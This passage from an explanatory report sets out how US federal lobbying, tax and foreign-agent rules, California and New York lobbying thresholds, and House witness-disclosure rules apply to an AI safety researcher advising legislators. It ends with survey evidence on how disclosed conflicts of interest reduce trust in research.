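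To qualify for the exception, a study that reflects a view on a bill also must not directly urge readers to contact legislators. Organization Z's study qualifies even though it calls a Senate bill much needed and names undecided members of the committee. It would not qualify if it also told readers to write to those members.

Alliance for Justice's *The Nonpartisan Analysis, Study, or Research Exception to IRS Lobbying Rules* recommends the exception to nonprofits as a way to "maximize their advocacy while minimizing their lobbying expenses." That is a fair description. If the researcher publishes a balanced report and later quotes it to an aide while arguing for a bill, the call is direct lobbying, but that later use doesn't turn the report into direct lobbying. (Using it in a campaign to make the public contact legislators can have that effect on its costs, under a separate rule.)

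Technical standards can get similar treatment. The regulation describes an organization that writes safety standards for electrical wiring. Electricians widely use the standards, and several states have made them law. Writing and publishing them isn't lobbying, because their main purpose was public safety. Only the cost of urging legislators to adopt them counts as lobbying. An institute that writes a testing standard for AI developers could make the same argument, which would be stronger if developers already used the standard.

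The definition of nonpartisan work does not require a researcher to tell readers who paid for it. In one of the pesticide examples, a funder gives a professor a grant for a book, takes no position and leaves the content to him. His book argues against pending bans but still qualifies as nonpartisan because it covers the disadvantages of pesticides fairly.

### General problems and technical advice

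Researchers can also discuss "broad social, economic, and similar problems" with legislators, even when a bill on the same subject is pending. The regulation gives pollution and population growth as examples. The discussion must not address the merits of a specific proposal or directly encourage people to take action on legislation. A researcher can therefore explain to an aide how AI models might help someone attack a power grid. If the aide then asks whether the senator's bill would help, answering may turn part of the conversation into lobbying.

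The exception for technical advice rarely covers informal advice, even when an aide asks for it, because the request has to be in writing and come from a legislative body, a committee or a subdivision of either. In the regulation's example, a member of Senator Doe's staff reads a newsletter's editorial column, which takes positions on bills, and writes to the publisher for more information. The publisher's reply, which takes a view on specific legislation, is direct lobbying unless another exception applies, because an individual senator's staff member is not a legislative body or a committee.

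*Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012), the part of the Code of Federal Regulations that covers private foundations, shows that whether a report counts as lobbying can depend on who requests it. In one example, a senator's staff telephone an organization, which sends the senator a report opposing a Supreme Court nominee. (A Senate confirmation vote counts as legislation.) The report is lobbying unless it qualifies as nonpartisan research, even if the senator asks for it in writing. If the committee considering the nomination makes the written request, the report is exempt, even though it recommends whether to confirm the nominee.

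A commenter asked the IRS in 1990 to accept spoken requests and requests from individual legislators. The IRS replied that the statute clearly ruled out both.

An adviser who receives a proper request may give opinions as well as information. In one example, a congressional committee considering scholarships for study abroad asks a foundation in writing how it selects students for its own program. In its answer, the foundation may also say whether it thinks Congress should adopt such a program. If the committee also invites any views the foundation considers relevant, the foundation may discuss the merits of alternatives. The IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures* explains that the answer must be available to every member of the committee. This gives the bill's opponents a chance to read the advice, which they wouldn't have if it were given in a private call.

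The LDA's exception for answers requires the answer to be in writing, while tax law's exception requires a written request.

### Four acts under both laws

The table applies both laws to the hypothetical researcher, who speaks for her charity to a Senate aide about a federal bill.

| What she does | Lobbying contact under the LDA? | Direct lobbying under tax law? |
|---|---|---|
| Explains a draft bill by phone without taking a side | Yes | No |
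| Recommends by phone that the senator adopt the draft | Yes | Yes |
| Answers the aide's question by email | No, if the aide asked for specific information | Yes, if the answer takes a view on specific legislation and isn't a balanced analysis |
| Publishes a balanced report that supports the bill | No | No |

For a single call, tax law and the LDA differ most in how they treat the neutral explanation. Congress amended the LDA in 1998 to let organizations with limits on their lobbying use their tax estimates in LDA reports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lobbying Registration and Disclosure*. The U.S. Code also lets a charity that reports its lobbying spending on its tax return use the tax definitions for the LDA's $16,000 registration threshold, so the difference can affect whether the charity has to register.

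If all 110 of the researcher's hours went into neutral explanation, she would still be a lobbyist under the LDA. But the charity's lobbying spending would be zero under the tax definitions, so it apparently wouldn't have to register. Choosing the tax definitions can also work against a charity, because they count lobbying of state legislatures and appeals to the public, which the LDA leaves out.

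### How much a charity may spend

By default, a public charity may lobby as long as lobbying isn't a "substantial part" of its activities. Congress hasn't set a percentage limit. The IRS considers all the facts in each case, including the money spent and the time paid staff and volunteers put in. A charity that lobbies too much in a single year can lose its tax exemption. If it does, it also owes a tax of 5 percent of that year's lobbying spending, and managers who knowingly agreed to the spending can owe another 5 percent.

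Congress created the alternative in 1976, partly because it knew some people believed the vague standard allowed "subjective and selective enforcement," as the IRS later put it. A charity opts in by filing Form 5768, and the choice lasts until the charity revokes it. Its limit then depends on its "exempt purpose expenditures," roughly what it spends on its charitable work. Churches and private foundations can't opt in.

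The rates in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) match the current table in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*. For the researcher's charity, if its whole $8 million budget counts, the limit works out as follows:

| Spending | Rate | Lobbying allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $6,500,000 | 5% | $325,000 |
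| Total: $8,000,000 | | $550,000 |

The charity may therefore spend $550,000 a year on lobbying, or just under 7 percent of its budget. The limit could be a little lower, because payments to a separate fundraising unit and the cost of managing an endowment don't count as exempt purpose expenditures. If $500,000 of the budget went to such a unit, the limit would fall by $25,000.

A charity's limit reaches its maximum of $1 million when the charity spends $17 million a year. That maximum was already $1 million in 1990, while the LDA's thresholds rise with inflation. Under this option, a university that spends $2 billion a year could spend only 0.05 percent of that on lobbying, so it might well prefer the vague standard.

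The charity may spend at most 25 percent of its total lobbying limit on grass roots lobbying, according to the Political Law Briefing (2026). This generally means messages to the public that take a view on specific legislation and encourage people to act on it, for example by writing to their senators. The researcher's charity could spend up to $137,500 on such messages. If it spent $600,000 on all lobbying, it would owe a 25 percent tax on the $50,000 above its total limit, or $12,500. It would lose its exemption only if it normally spent more than 150 percent of either limit, and the IRS judges this over four years.

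Informal advice costs little compared with these sums. If all the researcher's work in the quarter counted as lobbying, its $16,500 cost would use 3 percent of the $550,000 annual limit. At $150 an hour, the limit would cover about 3,670 hours, or nearly two people lobbying full time for a year. Unpaid volunteers' time doesn't count under this option unless the charity has expenses for it. An institute that pays for advertising or outside lobbyists is much more likely to reach the limit than one whose staff only talk to aides.

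### What private foundations can fund

The tax rules are much stricter for private foundations, which usually get their money from a few people or companies. The IRS taxes every dollar they spend on lobbying. The foundation initially owes 20 percent of the amount, and any manager who knowingly agreed to the spending owes 5 percent, up to $10,000, according to the Family Foundation Advisor's *Think Before Speaking* (2016). A foundation that fails to correct the spending can owe more. The exceptions for balanced research and technical advice still apply, so a foundation's own staff can publish studies and answer a committee's written request.

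The IRS sometimes enforces this tax. In *Parks v. Commissioner* (U.S. Tax Court, 2015), the IRS had determined that a foundation and its manager owed tax on $639,073 spent on short radio messages broadcast over four tax years. Those messages were public, so the case offers little evidence of how the IRS would learn that a foundation's program officer had privately urged an aide to support a bill.

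Foundations can still fund charities that lobby. A foundation owes no tax on a general support grant that isn't earmarked for lobbying, even if the charity later spends the money on lobbying. A grant is earmarked if the foundation and the charity have agreed, orally or in writing, to use it for a particular purpose.

A foundation's grant to a specific project must also not exceed the project's non-lobbying budget. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations, a charity plans a $200,000 project and budgets $20,000 of it for lobbying. A foundation can give the project up to $180,000 without owing tax. If it gives the full $200,000, it owes tax on $20,000.

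The foundation may rely on the charity's budget unless it has reason to doubt the figures. In another example, a charity says it will spend half of a $100,000 annual project budget on lobbying but spends $90,000. The foundation learns of this and still pays its next $40,000 installment, and the charity again spends $90,000 on lobbying. Only $10,000 of the second year's budget went to other work, so the foundation owes tax on the remaining $30,000 of its installment.

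In the hypothetical case, the foundation that provides most of the charity's budget would owe no tax for the researcher's advice if it gave general support. If it had instead agreed with the charity to pay $16,500 for her to argue for the bill, it would owe an initial tax of $3,300.

These rules give foundations a good reason to stay out of their grantees' lobbying decisions. Staying out protects the grantee's independence to some extent and helps keep the foundation's name off the LDA register, which does not list passive donors.

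### Why groups add a 501(c)(4) arm

A charity that wants to lobby beyond its limit can set up an affiliated organization under section 501(c)(4), the category for social welfare groups. These groups may do "an unlimited amount of lobbying," according to the Congressional Research Service (2010). They may also take part in election campaigns as long as that isn't their primary activity, while 501(c)(3) charities may not. However, donors generally can't deduct their gifts as charitable contributions, and a 501(c)(4) that lobbies can't receive federal grants or loans.

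A charity can't avoid its lobbying limit by passing money to the new arm. The IRS can treat such a transfer as lobbying by the charity unless the charity restricts the money to a specific project that involves no lobbying and keeps records of how the money is used. The arm therefore needs other donors to add much to the group's lobbying budget.

Sharing staff can also make LDA registration more likely, because the time test applies separately to each client. If the researcher spent a quarter of her time working for the 501(c)(4), 26 hours of lobbying activities in three months would meet the test for that client.

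The two organizations may have similar names and the same experts but different donors. If a researcher says only which group she works for, an aide may not know which one is paying for the call.

### What the annual tax return reveals

Most sizable tax-exempt organizations file an annual return, Form 990, that anyone can inspect, including its lobbying schedule, the IRS's *Political Campaign and Lobbying Activities* (2024). A charity that has opted for the fixed limits on lobbying reports its total spending on direct and grass roots lobbying. It skips the part of the form for other charities, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule C (Form 990)* (2023). Those other charities have to describe their lobbying in detail, as JRCPA's *Tax Brief* explains. A charity that chose the clearer, fixed limits can therefore disclose less about its lobbying than one that didn't.

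If the researcher spent the quarter arguing for the bill, the charity would include the cost in the annual lobbying total on its return, but it would not have to name her, the Senate office or the bill. If she only gave neutral explanations, their cost would not count toward the total, and the lobbying schedule would not show that the charity had advised the Senate.

Charities report their donors on a separate schedule. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024), a charity with broad public support lists each donor who gave at least $5,000 and more than 2 percent of its total contributions. The IRS receives the names, but the charity may remove them from the public copy. A reader could see that someone gave the researcher's charity more than $4 million without learning who.

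The foundation's own return is more useful, because private foundations have to publish their donors' names as well as their grants. A reader who suspects a connection could find the grant to the charity there, and might find the founder listed as a donor. But the founder's personal AI shares don't have to appear on either return. If he had given directly to the charity, his name wouldn't have to appear on any public return.

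Donors to a 501(c)(4) have even more privacy. These groups must tell the IRS the amounts donated but no longer the donors' names, according to Inside Political Law's *Reporting Donors Names to IRS No Longer Required for Certain Nonprofits* (2020). They must keep the names in their records in case the IRS asks for them.

The Treasury announced in April 2026 that it would revise Form 990 to show more about government grants, government contracts and fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity handles money for a project that has no tax exemption of its own. The announcement did not specify the new questions, according to EY's *Treasury announces pending Form 990 revisions amid push for greater transparency* (2026). More detail on fiscal sponsorship could help readers trace money to small AI safety projects, but the announced topics don't include lobbying or the names of private donors.

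## State registers, hearings, fellowships and foreign funding

If the researcher in the hypothetical case had advised a state legislator rather than a Senate office, state lobbying law would have applied instead of the LDA. State lobbying law now matters to many AI safety researchers because two states have enacted major AI safety laws: California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December. Both require large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

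California decides whether an employee is a lobbyist by how much of her working month she spends communicating with officials. New York goes by how much money is put into the lobbying over a year, and its threshold is low.

### California's one-third test

Under the *2025 California Code* (2025), an employee is a lobbyist if her "principal duties" are to communicate with state officials to influence legislation or agency decisions. Under *Definition of Lobbyist*, a regulation from the state's ethics agency, the Fair Political Practices Commission, she meets that test if she spends at least one-third of her paid time in a calendar month communicating directly with officials for that purpose.

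Direct communication includes testimony to a legislative committee and written answers to an official's questions, both of which the LDA exempts. California does exempt "purely technical data or analysis," but only when it goes to an administrative agency. A researcher may be able to use this exception if she sends a state agency a list of the largest AI training runs, but not if she sends the same list to a legislator's aide.

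The principal purpose of the communication must still be to exert influence, for example by supporting, opposing or modifying a bill. A researcher who answers an aide's factual question and has no interest in what happens to the bill therefore has a good argument that her time doesn't count. Whether the aide asked first makes no difference to this argument, which depends on her purpose.

Under another exception, an employee who meets an official as a subject matter expert isn't engaged in direct communication if she accompanies her employer's registered lobbyist. An AI company's safety researcher could therefore brief legislators all month alongside the company's lobbyist without becoming a lobbyist herself, while a researcher from a small institute who goes alone has to count her time.

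The hypothetical researcher works about 173 hours a month, so one-third of her time is about 58 hours. Her 20 hours of calls fall well short of that, even if she made them all in one month. The memo is harder to classify because correspondence counts, but the regulation doesn't specify whether that includes time spent writing. If it does, and she finished the calls and the memo in the same month, she would reach 60 hours, or 35 percent, and would be a lobbyist.

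Under the Fair Political Practices Commission's *Lobbying Manual* (2019), only direct communication counts toward this test, so her background research apparently does not. Alliance for Justice (2023) more cautiously advises nonprofits to count preparation and travel, and puts the threshold for a full-time employee at about 45 hours a month.

Even if the researcher isn't a lobbyist, her charity may have to report its spending. An organization that has no lobbyist or lobbying firm must file a report for any quarter in which it spends $5,000 or more to influence state legislation or rules. An employee's pay counts toward the $5,000 if she spends at least 10 percent of her time in a month on this work, including preparation. In one of the manual's examples, a company has to file because an employee spent more than 10 percent of a month preparing and giving testimony in Sacramento, at a cost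 of over $5,000.

Self-employed advisers face a stricter test. Someone who lobbies for anyone other than her employer is a lobbyist once she is entitled to $2,000 in a month for direct communication, which takes a little over 13 hours at $150 an hour. Payments from different clients are counted together, so a contractor who gets $1,500 from a company and $700 from a trade association has to register. If a client pays her $2,000 or more for both lobbying and other work, the state can presume it was all for lobbying unless she has evidence otherwise. An adviser who does research for a client and also calls legislators on its behalf therefore has reason to itemize her invoices. Unpaid volunteers are not lobbyists.

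### New York's $5,000 test

Lobbying in New York means any attempt to influence the passage or defeat of state legislation, including a bill that someone intends to introduce, according to the statute on the New York State Senate website. The New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Reportable Lobbying Activity*, in force since January 2025, requires registration once pay and expenses for lobbying exceed $5,000 in a calendar year, regardless of the share of anyone's time spent on it. An organization that lobbies for itself counts as its own lobbyist, and the total includes pay for work that furthers the lobbying as well as for the conversations themselves. At $150 an hour, the charity would pass the threshold after just over 33 hours of the researcher's time in a year.

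But New York exempts more than California does when officials ask for help. Its statute exempts responses to a "request for information or comments" from the legislature or one of its committees or officers. Because the exemption covers comments, a researcher who receives a request can criticize a draft bill's definition, and probably suggest a better one, without that counting as lobbying. She can also reply orally, whereas the LDA would require a written reply.

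The New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Statutory Exceptions* narrows this exception by requiring that the request be specific and that the adviser not have urged the official to make it. If a researcher suggests that an aide ask her for a memo, his emailed request doesn't qualify. It is also unclear whether an aide to an ordinary member counts as an "officer" of the legislature, so a cautious adviser would want the request to come from a committee.

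New York also has an exception for technical experts at meetings. Under the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Direct Lobbying*, as it stood in March 2024, a person is not directly lobbying if she attends a meeting simply to provide technical information and has no role in the strategy, planning or messaging of the lobbying effort. The exception covers an engineer who attends only to explain how a test works, but it wouldn't cover the hypothetical researcher if she had also decided which amendment to push for.

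The table compares the results, assuming she argued for a draft bill without being asked, spread the work evenly over three months, and did all the charity's lobbying for the year. The LDA column also assumes a federal bill and a Senate office.

| Her work | LDA | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours of calls ($3,000) | Nothing to file | Nothing to file | Nothing to file |
| Calls and a 40-hour memo ($9,000) | Nothing to file | Charity reports its spending | Charity registers |
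| Calls, memo and 50 hours of research ($16,500) | Charity registers | Charity reports its spending | Charity registers |

A researcher who has learned in Washington that a few dozen hours of advice don't require registration could easily make the mistake of assuming the same in Albany. Working for a public university doesn't exempt the researcher, because New York's exemption for public employees excludes college staff, as the LDA's does.

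Registered lobbyists in New York must file a report every two months, and their clients must file two a year. The filings name the individuals who lobbied directly, and some clients must also disclose their sources of funding, which the federal register seldom shows. MultiState, a government relations firm, reports that the state raised its registration fee to $250 a year in 2026. From the 2027–2028 registration period, lobbyists who miss mandatory training will owe $25 for each day they are late.

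### What House witnesses disclose

A researcher who testifies at a congressional hearing makes no lobbying contact, but in the House she has to disclose certain funding. Nongovernmental witnesses do this on a "Truth in Testimony" form, which they file with a written statement and a curriculum vitae. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) lists what they must disclose:

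- federal grants and contracts related to the hearing's subject that the witness, or an organization she represents, received in the past 36 months, with the source and amount of each
- related grants, contracts and payments from foreign governments over the same period, with the amount and country
- any fiduciary role, such as director, officer or adviser, at an organization with an interest in the subject

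The committee must publish the disclosures 24 hours before the witness appears if practicable, and no later than one day after. The grant questions on a form posted by the House Science Committee also cover organizations for which the witness is a fiduciary.

Suppose the committee invites the hypothetical researcher to testify about testing AI models. She would list any grant her charity had for that work from the National Science Foundation or the UK government's AI Security Institute, and any role she had advising an AI company. But she could leave out the foundation that provides most of the charity's budget, and the foundation's founder's shares in AI companies, because the rule covers only government money and her own roles. This is a large omission for AI safety groups, which depend heavily on private philanthropy.

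Some committees ask for more. The House Foreign Affairs Committee requires witnesses to disclose foreign government funding they are still negotiating. The House Armed Services Committee asks about money from weapons manufacturers, according to *How corporate, foreign influence creeps into Congress* in the magazine Responsible Statecraft. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for more disclosure, publishes the magazine. At a hearing on swarms of autonomous drones, a Hudson Institute fellow listed Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and General Atomics. A similar question about money from AI developers would reveal much more about most AI witnesses than the question about foreign governments does.

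### How witnesses read "related"

Witnesses decide for themselves which grants are related to the subject of a hearing. The Project On Government Oversight's *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?* examined forms that witnesses filed with three House committees from 2016 to 2018, under an earlier version of the rule, and found that some think tanks read "related" very narrowly. No Atlantic Council witness disclosed any related foreign funding, although the council's annual report listed more than a dozen foreign governments or government-owned companies as major donors. The United Arab Emirates alone gave at least $1 million in 2017. Council witnesses also left out federal money, though six US government offices were among the major donors.

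Some of those omissions may have been correct. A hearing on "Reforming the National Security Council" has no obvious connection to a grant from a Gulf state, and the group acknowledges that a donor's interest in broad hearings is hard to judge. A narrow reading is harder to defend when the donor's interests plainly overlap with the hearing's subject. In May 2019, for example, four think tank experts testified about China's influence in Europe. According to the Investigative Reporting Workshop, three of their employers had received money from European countries with an apparent interest in the subject, but only two of the witnesses disclosed it.

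AI hearings would raise the same problem. If a government pays an institute to study the security of AI models, one witness from the institute could list the grant at a hearing on chip exports and another could omit it as unrelated, and neither would clearly be wrong.

Witnesses can also avoid the question by testifying in a personal capacity, because the rule covers only organizations that the witness represents. A spokesman for the House Rules Committee told the Project On Government Oversight that this depends on the invitation, and that an expert whom the committee invites as an individual doesn't have to disclose her employer's funding. Brookings Institution witnesses declared that their views were personal, but most still ticked "yes" for foreign funding and linked to a list of the institution's donors.

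Most think tank witnesses seem to have continued testifying as individuals rather than for their employers. Responsible Statecraft found that 90 of 137, about two-thirds, did so after 2021. One fellow at the American Enterprise Institute first wrote on her form that she represented her employer, then crossed that out in pen. Members of Congress may still give such a witness more credence because of her employer's reputation. In the earlier review, committees almost always introduced Brookings experts by their Brookings titles.

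Compliance with the rest of the rule was patchy. About 10 percent of nongovernmental witnesses at the Foreign Affairs Committee and 26 percent at Appropriations didn't file the form. At Armed Services, 77 percent had no form online, though the committee admitted it hadn't posted every form it received. Of the seven Appropriations witnesses who reported foreign funding, only three gave the required details. Witnesses who didn't comply risked only criticism from a member on the House floor.

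The Senate has no equivalent rule. A researcher could give the same testimony to House and Senate committees and have to disclose her government grants only to the House committee.

### The same expert in a private briefing

The form applies only to hearings. If the researcher had briefed the House committee's aides by phone the day before, telling them exactly what she later told its members, she would not have had to file anything with the committee. There would also have been no published statement of her views for other experts to check.

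Unlike the testimony, the private call can be a lobbying contact. But neither a lobbying report nor the duty to name her client when an aide asks would normally reveal her government grants.

Aides may use a private adviser's briefing to write members' questions or the bill itself. The adviser can therefore have more influence than a witness while disclosing less.

### Fellows inside congressional offices

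Some experts work in congressional offices as fellows paid by outside organizations. They may stay for months and draft memos, questions and bill text alongside the regular staff. The Horizon Institute for Public Service has placed fellows who work on AI, and its funding became the subject of a public dispute.

Under the LDA, a fellow counts as a covered official, someone whom others lobby, because the definition on the U.S. Senate website includes anyone "functioning in the capacity of an employee" of a member or committee. If the hypothetical researcher calls a fellow in a senator's office to recommend an amendment, she makes a lobbying contact, just as she would by calling a salaried aide.

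A fellow who passes a recommendation on to a senator is normally doing her job for the senator's office. She doesn't become a lobbyist for the organization that pays her unless it also employs her to press its position. The lobbying register therefore usually doesn't show who pays a fellow, however much she contributes to a bill.

Congress has separate rules for fellows paid by outside sources. Under Senate Rule 41, an office can't use someone's full-time services for more than 90 days in a year unless she is a government employee or agrees in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. The code covers gifts, outside income and conflicts of interest. If an outside source pays someone to work in a Senate office for more than four weeks, her supervisor must also report the source and the amount to the Select Committee on Ethics when she starts and every quarter after that. These reports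 identify the organization that pays the fellow, but not necessarily the foundation or individual that funds it.

The House puts more weight on what fellows do. Under its ethics manual, offices are not to assign them duties that would benefit the sponsoring organization, other than by broadening the fellow's knowledge. This rule is easy to apply to an engineer whose company wants a federal contract, but much harder when a nonprofit sponsors fellows because it wants Congress to take AI risks more seriously, since a fellow's ordinary work on an AI bill could advance that goal.

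Neither chamber's rules require a fellow to disclose her funding at the start of every conversation. An outside researcher who hears from "someone in the senator's office" may not realize that the person is a fellow.

### When foreign money matters

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), passed in 1938, can require an adviser to register with the Justice Department after far less work than the LDA does, because it has no minimum hours or dollars. It covers people who act in the United States at the order or request of a foreign principal, or under its direction or control, and who engage in certain activities, such as trying to influence US policy. A foreign principal can be a government, political party, company or other organization based abroad.

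A foreign grant doesn't by itself make a researcher a foreign agent under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. Suppose a foreign ministry pays her charity to test AI models and leaves her free to publish whatever she finds. If she later calls a Senate aide on her own initiative, she isn't obviously acting for the ministry. But if she calls because a ministry official asked her to raise an amendment, that one call could make her a foreign agent. The act can also cover someone who acts at the request of an organization that a foreign principal mostly finances, so an institute with one dominant foreign donor has particular reason to get legal advice.

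FARA exempts people who engage only in genuine "religious, scholastic, academic, or scientific pursuits" or the fine arts. Under the Justice Department's regulations, they lose the exemption if they engage in political activities for the foreign principal, which include trying to change US policy. The exemption should protect a professor who uses a foreign government's grant to publish a study of chip smuggling, but it won't if she also lobbies Congress on chips at that government's request.

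FARA also exempts people who register under the LDA, unless a foreign government or political party is the main beneficiary of their work. A researcher may therefore be able to register under the LDA instead of FARA when lobbying for a foreign AI company, but not when lobbying for a foreign ministry.

The recent prosecution of Sue Mi Terry, a former CIA analyst, shows how prosecutors can use FARA against a think tank expert. Terry held senior posts at the Wilson Center and the Council on Foreign Relations and testified to Congress three times between 2016 and 2022. In July 2024, prosecutors charged her with acting as an unregistered agent of South Korea. They accused her of promoting its positions in the media and giving its officials access to US officials, in return for luxury gifts. The indictment also cited her Truth in Testimony forms, on which she had declared that she was not a registered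 foreign agent, which was literally true. According to Responsible Statecraft, she was otherwise more open than many witnesses, and her 2022 form listed dozens of the Wilson Center's foreign government donors.

The Justice Department put the case on hold in October 2026, weeks before the trial, according to the Associated Press' *US halts prosecution of former CIA analyst accused of aiding South Korean intelligence* (2026). Terry agreed that she had shared notes from an off-the-record meeting with the secretary of state and accepted handbags and coats worth about $9,245. She did not admit wrongdoing, according to Reuters' *US to drop S. Korea intelligence case against ex-CIA analyst* (2026), and prosecutors will drop the charges after 12 months if she complies with restrictions on travel and contacts. Prosecutors gave no detailed reason for the decision. Without a trial, the case offers researchers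 little guidance on distinguishing independent expertise from work for a foreign government, and its facts were far from those of an ordinary research grant.

The Justice Department has been trying to rewrite its Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) regulations since 2021. It published a proposal in January 2025, just before President Trump took office. Then-Attorney General Pamela Bondi made FARA enforcement a lower priority, which left the proposal's future in doubt, according to FARA.us's *Final Rules Finally*. But the department kept the proposal when it withdrew dozens of other regulatory actions that year, according to Covington's *DOJ Withdraws Dozens of Regulatory Actions, Keeps FARA NPRM* (2025).

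In August 2026 the Justice Department announced that it was considering a final rule with "many, but not all, of" the proposed changes, according to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026). It expects the rule to expand exemptions that corporations and law firms commonly use and to clarify how to label digital media. Academics and nonprofit researchers will therefore probably gain less than companies.

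## Experiments on how the public and experts judge disclosed conflicts

US law does not require the researcher in the hypothetical case to tell a Senate aide that the founder of her charity's main funder owns shares in an AI company. If she told him anyway, he might trust her advice less. In surveys of economists, doctors and the American public, conflicts of interest made many people less trusting. Researchers found little or no loss of trust when people judged research as part of their normal work, or judged a single study without knowing the purpose of the experiment.

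### A survey of economists and the public

The most detailed results come from a survey in the autumn of 2023. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) surveyed a representative sample of 1,500 Americans and analyzed answers from the 1,280 who passed an attention check. They also surveyed 1,246 academic economists, 469 from selective research networks or an expert panel and 777 from a broader mailing list.

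The survey was a vignette experiment, in which people judge descriptions of cases whose details vary at random. Each person read nine cases, seven about economics and two about science. In one, a study had found that a trading strategy made money. Respondents rated how much they believed the finding. They then learned that the author had received money from a company that used such strategies, and rated how this changed their trust. Depending on the respondent, the money was a research grant or a consulting fee, and the amount was $10,000, $100,000 or $1 million.

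On average, learning about a conflict reduced trust by 28 percent. In the economics cases, trust fell by 34 percent among the public, 29 percent among economists on the mailing list and 25 percent among the selected economists.

These percentages depend on how the researchers turned words into numbers. Respondents chose phrases such as "It somewhat undermines my trust in the results," which Barrios and colleagues counted as a 20 percent fall, and they counted "seriously undermines" as 50 percent. The AI model GPT-4o, asked to convert the same phrases, produced 50 and 75 percent. The survey is therefore better at showing which conflicts worry people most than at measuring how much trust they lose.

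| What respondents learned | Average fall in trust |
|---|---|
| The company that supplied the data could review the paper and control which findings became public | 52% |
| The author was seeking a seat on a company board | 42% |
| The author received a consulting fee from an interested company | 40% |
| A supermarket chain had paid the author $400,000 as an expert witness | 36% |
| The author received a research grant from an interested company | 34% |
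| The Justice Department had paid the author $400,000 as an expert witness | 21% |
| An interested company supplied the data | 20% |
| The author was a Republican and a large donor to the party's candidates | 18% |
| The author was a Democrat and a large donor to the party's candidates | 16% |
| The author had written a book that supported the same conclusion | 12% |

The size of a payment made little difference. A $10,000 consulting fee reduced trust by 37 percent, and a $1 million fee reduced it by 44 percent. Barrios and colleagues think this fits a view of bias as motivated reasoning, in which researchers come to favor convenient conclusions without deliberately selling them. A simpler possible explanation is that each respondent saw only one amount and had nothing to compare it with, and many people may not know whether $10,000 is a lot for a consulting economist. The selected economists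 did react to the size of a grant. Their trust fell by 21 percent for $10,000 and 32 percent for $1 million.

Control over the results affected trust more than money did. In a case about a credit card company's business practices, respondents knew that the company had supplied the data. Trust fell by 52 percent among those who then learned that the company could review the paper and control which findings became public. It rose by 12 percent among those who learned that the company had waived this right. (The paper on this experiment later gives the rise as 17 percent.) Economists accounted for nearly all of the increase, since the public's trust rose by only 3 percent, which could be due to chance.

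A researcher whose funder has no say over her work may therefore benefit from saying so, at least with listeners who know how funders can interfere. But listeners have to believe her. When Barrios and colleagues asked economists whether they had disclosed their own conflicts adequately, 78 percent answered "yes." Only 2 percent said the same of economists in general, although another 43 percent chose "mostly."

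### Findings that go against the author's interest

People also considered whether a finding suited the interested party. When a ride-sharing company had supplied the data, trust fell by 27 percent if the study favored the industry and by 13 percent if it didn't. Similarly, trust fell by 32 percent when a Republican donor found that access to abortion had no effect on women's earnings, but it did not fall measurably when a Republican donor found that access raised them.

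In the hypothetical case, strict regulation might reduce the value of the founder's AI shares, so the researcher would be going against his financial interest if she recommended a stricter bill. The survey suggests that disclosing the shares would then reduce trust in her less than if she recommended a weaker bill. However, the aide may suspect that the founder supports the charity because he wants stricter laws. In that case, the aide learns little from the shares, because her advice is what he would expect the founder to want.

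A researcher's reputation can also depend on what a study concludes. The survey tested this with a study of income taxes and growth, whose author had written a book in favor of higher taxes. Economists' trust fell by 5 percent when the new study agreed with the book and rose by 4 percent when it didn't. The public's trust fell by 19 percent either way. If policy audiences react as the economists did, a researcher who has long argued that AI could be catastrophic would lose little trust by disclosing those views. But the economists may have been lenient because most academics have published views to defend.

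Economists also seemed more forgiving of conflicts in their own specialty. When an author had received $1 million in consulting fees from a trading company, trust fell by 15 percent among finance specialists and 36 percent among specialists in industrial organization, who study competition between firms. In the case of the supermarket chain's $400,000 expert witness, which concerned competition, trust fell by 39 percent among finance specialists and 23 percent among industrial organization specialists.

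Finance specialists initially trusted the finding slightly more than other economists did, which counts against the explanation that they reacted less because they already expected such conflicts in finance research. Barrios and colleagues conclude that specialists underestimate the bias in their own field. This is plausible, and it would mean that AI safety researchers are poor judges of which of their own ties an outsider would want to know about. But the evidence is thin, because each of these four figures is based on only about a dozen to thirty answers, judging by the shares of specialists in the sample.

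### Why a 28 percent fall becomes a 39 percent discount

Barrios and colleagues also estimated that a conflicted paper is worth 39 percent less to readers than an identical paper without a conflict. This estimate is larger than the fall in trust because readers suspect some conflicts before disclosure.

Suppose a paper shifts readers' beliefs by 100 points when they know it is free of conflicts. Readers who know nothing about the author's interests will discount it somewhat, in case there is a conflict. If they then learn that there is one, their trust falls from this lower starting point, so the 28 percent fall leaves out the part of the discount they had already applied.

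To estimate that part, the researchers needed to know how often readers expect conflicts. They checked 551 papers published in the American Economic Review from 2019 to 2023, found a potential conflict in 39 percent of them, and assumed that readers expect the same rate. The 39 percent figure matches the final discount only by coincidence.

If a conflicted paper is worth *x* points, a reader who doesn't know whether there is a conflict values the paper at 0.39*x* + 0.61 × 100. Disclosure reduces this by 28 percent, to *x*:

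*x* = 0.72 × (0.39*x* + 61)

Solving this gives *x* = 61, so the conflicted paper is worth 39 percent less than the clean one. In general, if *r* is the fall in trust and *λ* is the share of papers that readers expect to be conflicted, the discount is *r* / (1 − *λ*(1 − *r*)).

The result depends heavily on *λ*. If readers expected no conflicts, the discount would be 28 percent, the same as the fall in trust. If they expected conflicts in 60 percent of papers, it would be 49 percent. Few members of the public probably know how often authors in the American Economic Review have conflicts, so the 39 percent figure is much less certain than the 28 percent one.

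The reasoning still applies to informal advice. An aide who assumes that everyone who calls about AI has an interest will hardly react when a caller admits to one. He may care about conflicts but have discounted the advice before the call began, as he would even for a caller with no conflict. Barrios and colleagues see this discounting as a harm that conflicted authors do to everyone else, and that credible disclosure could reduce.

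### Did the survey invite the expected answer?

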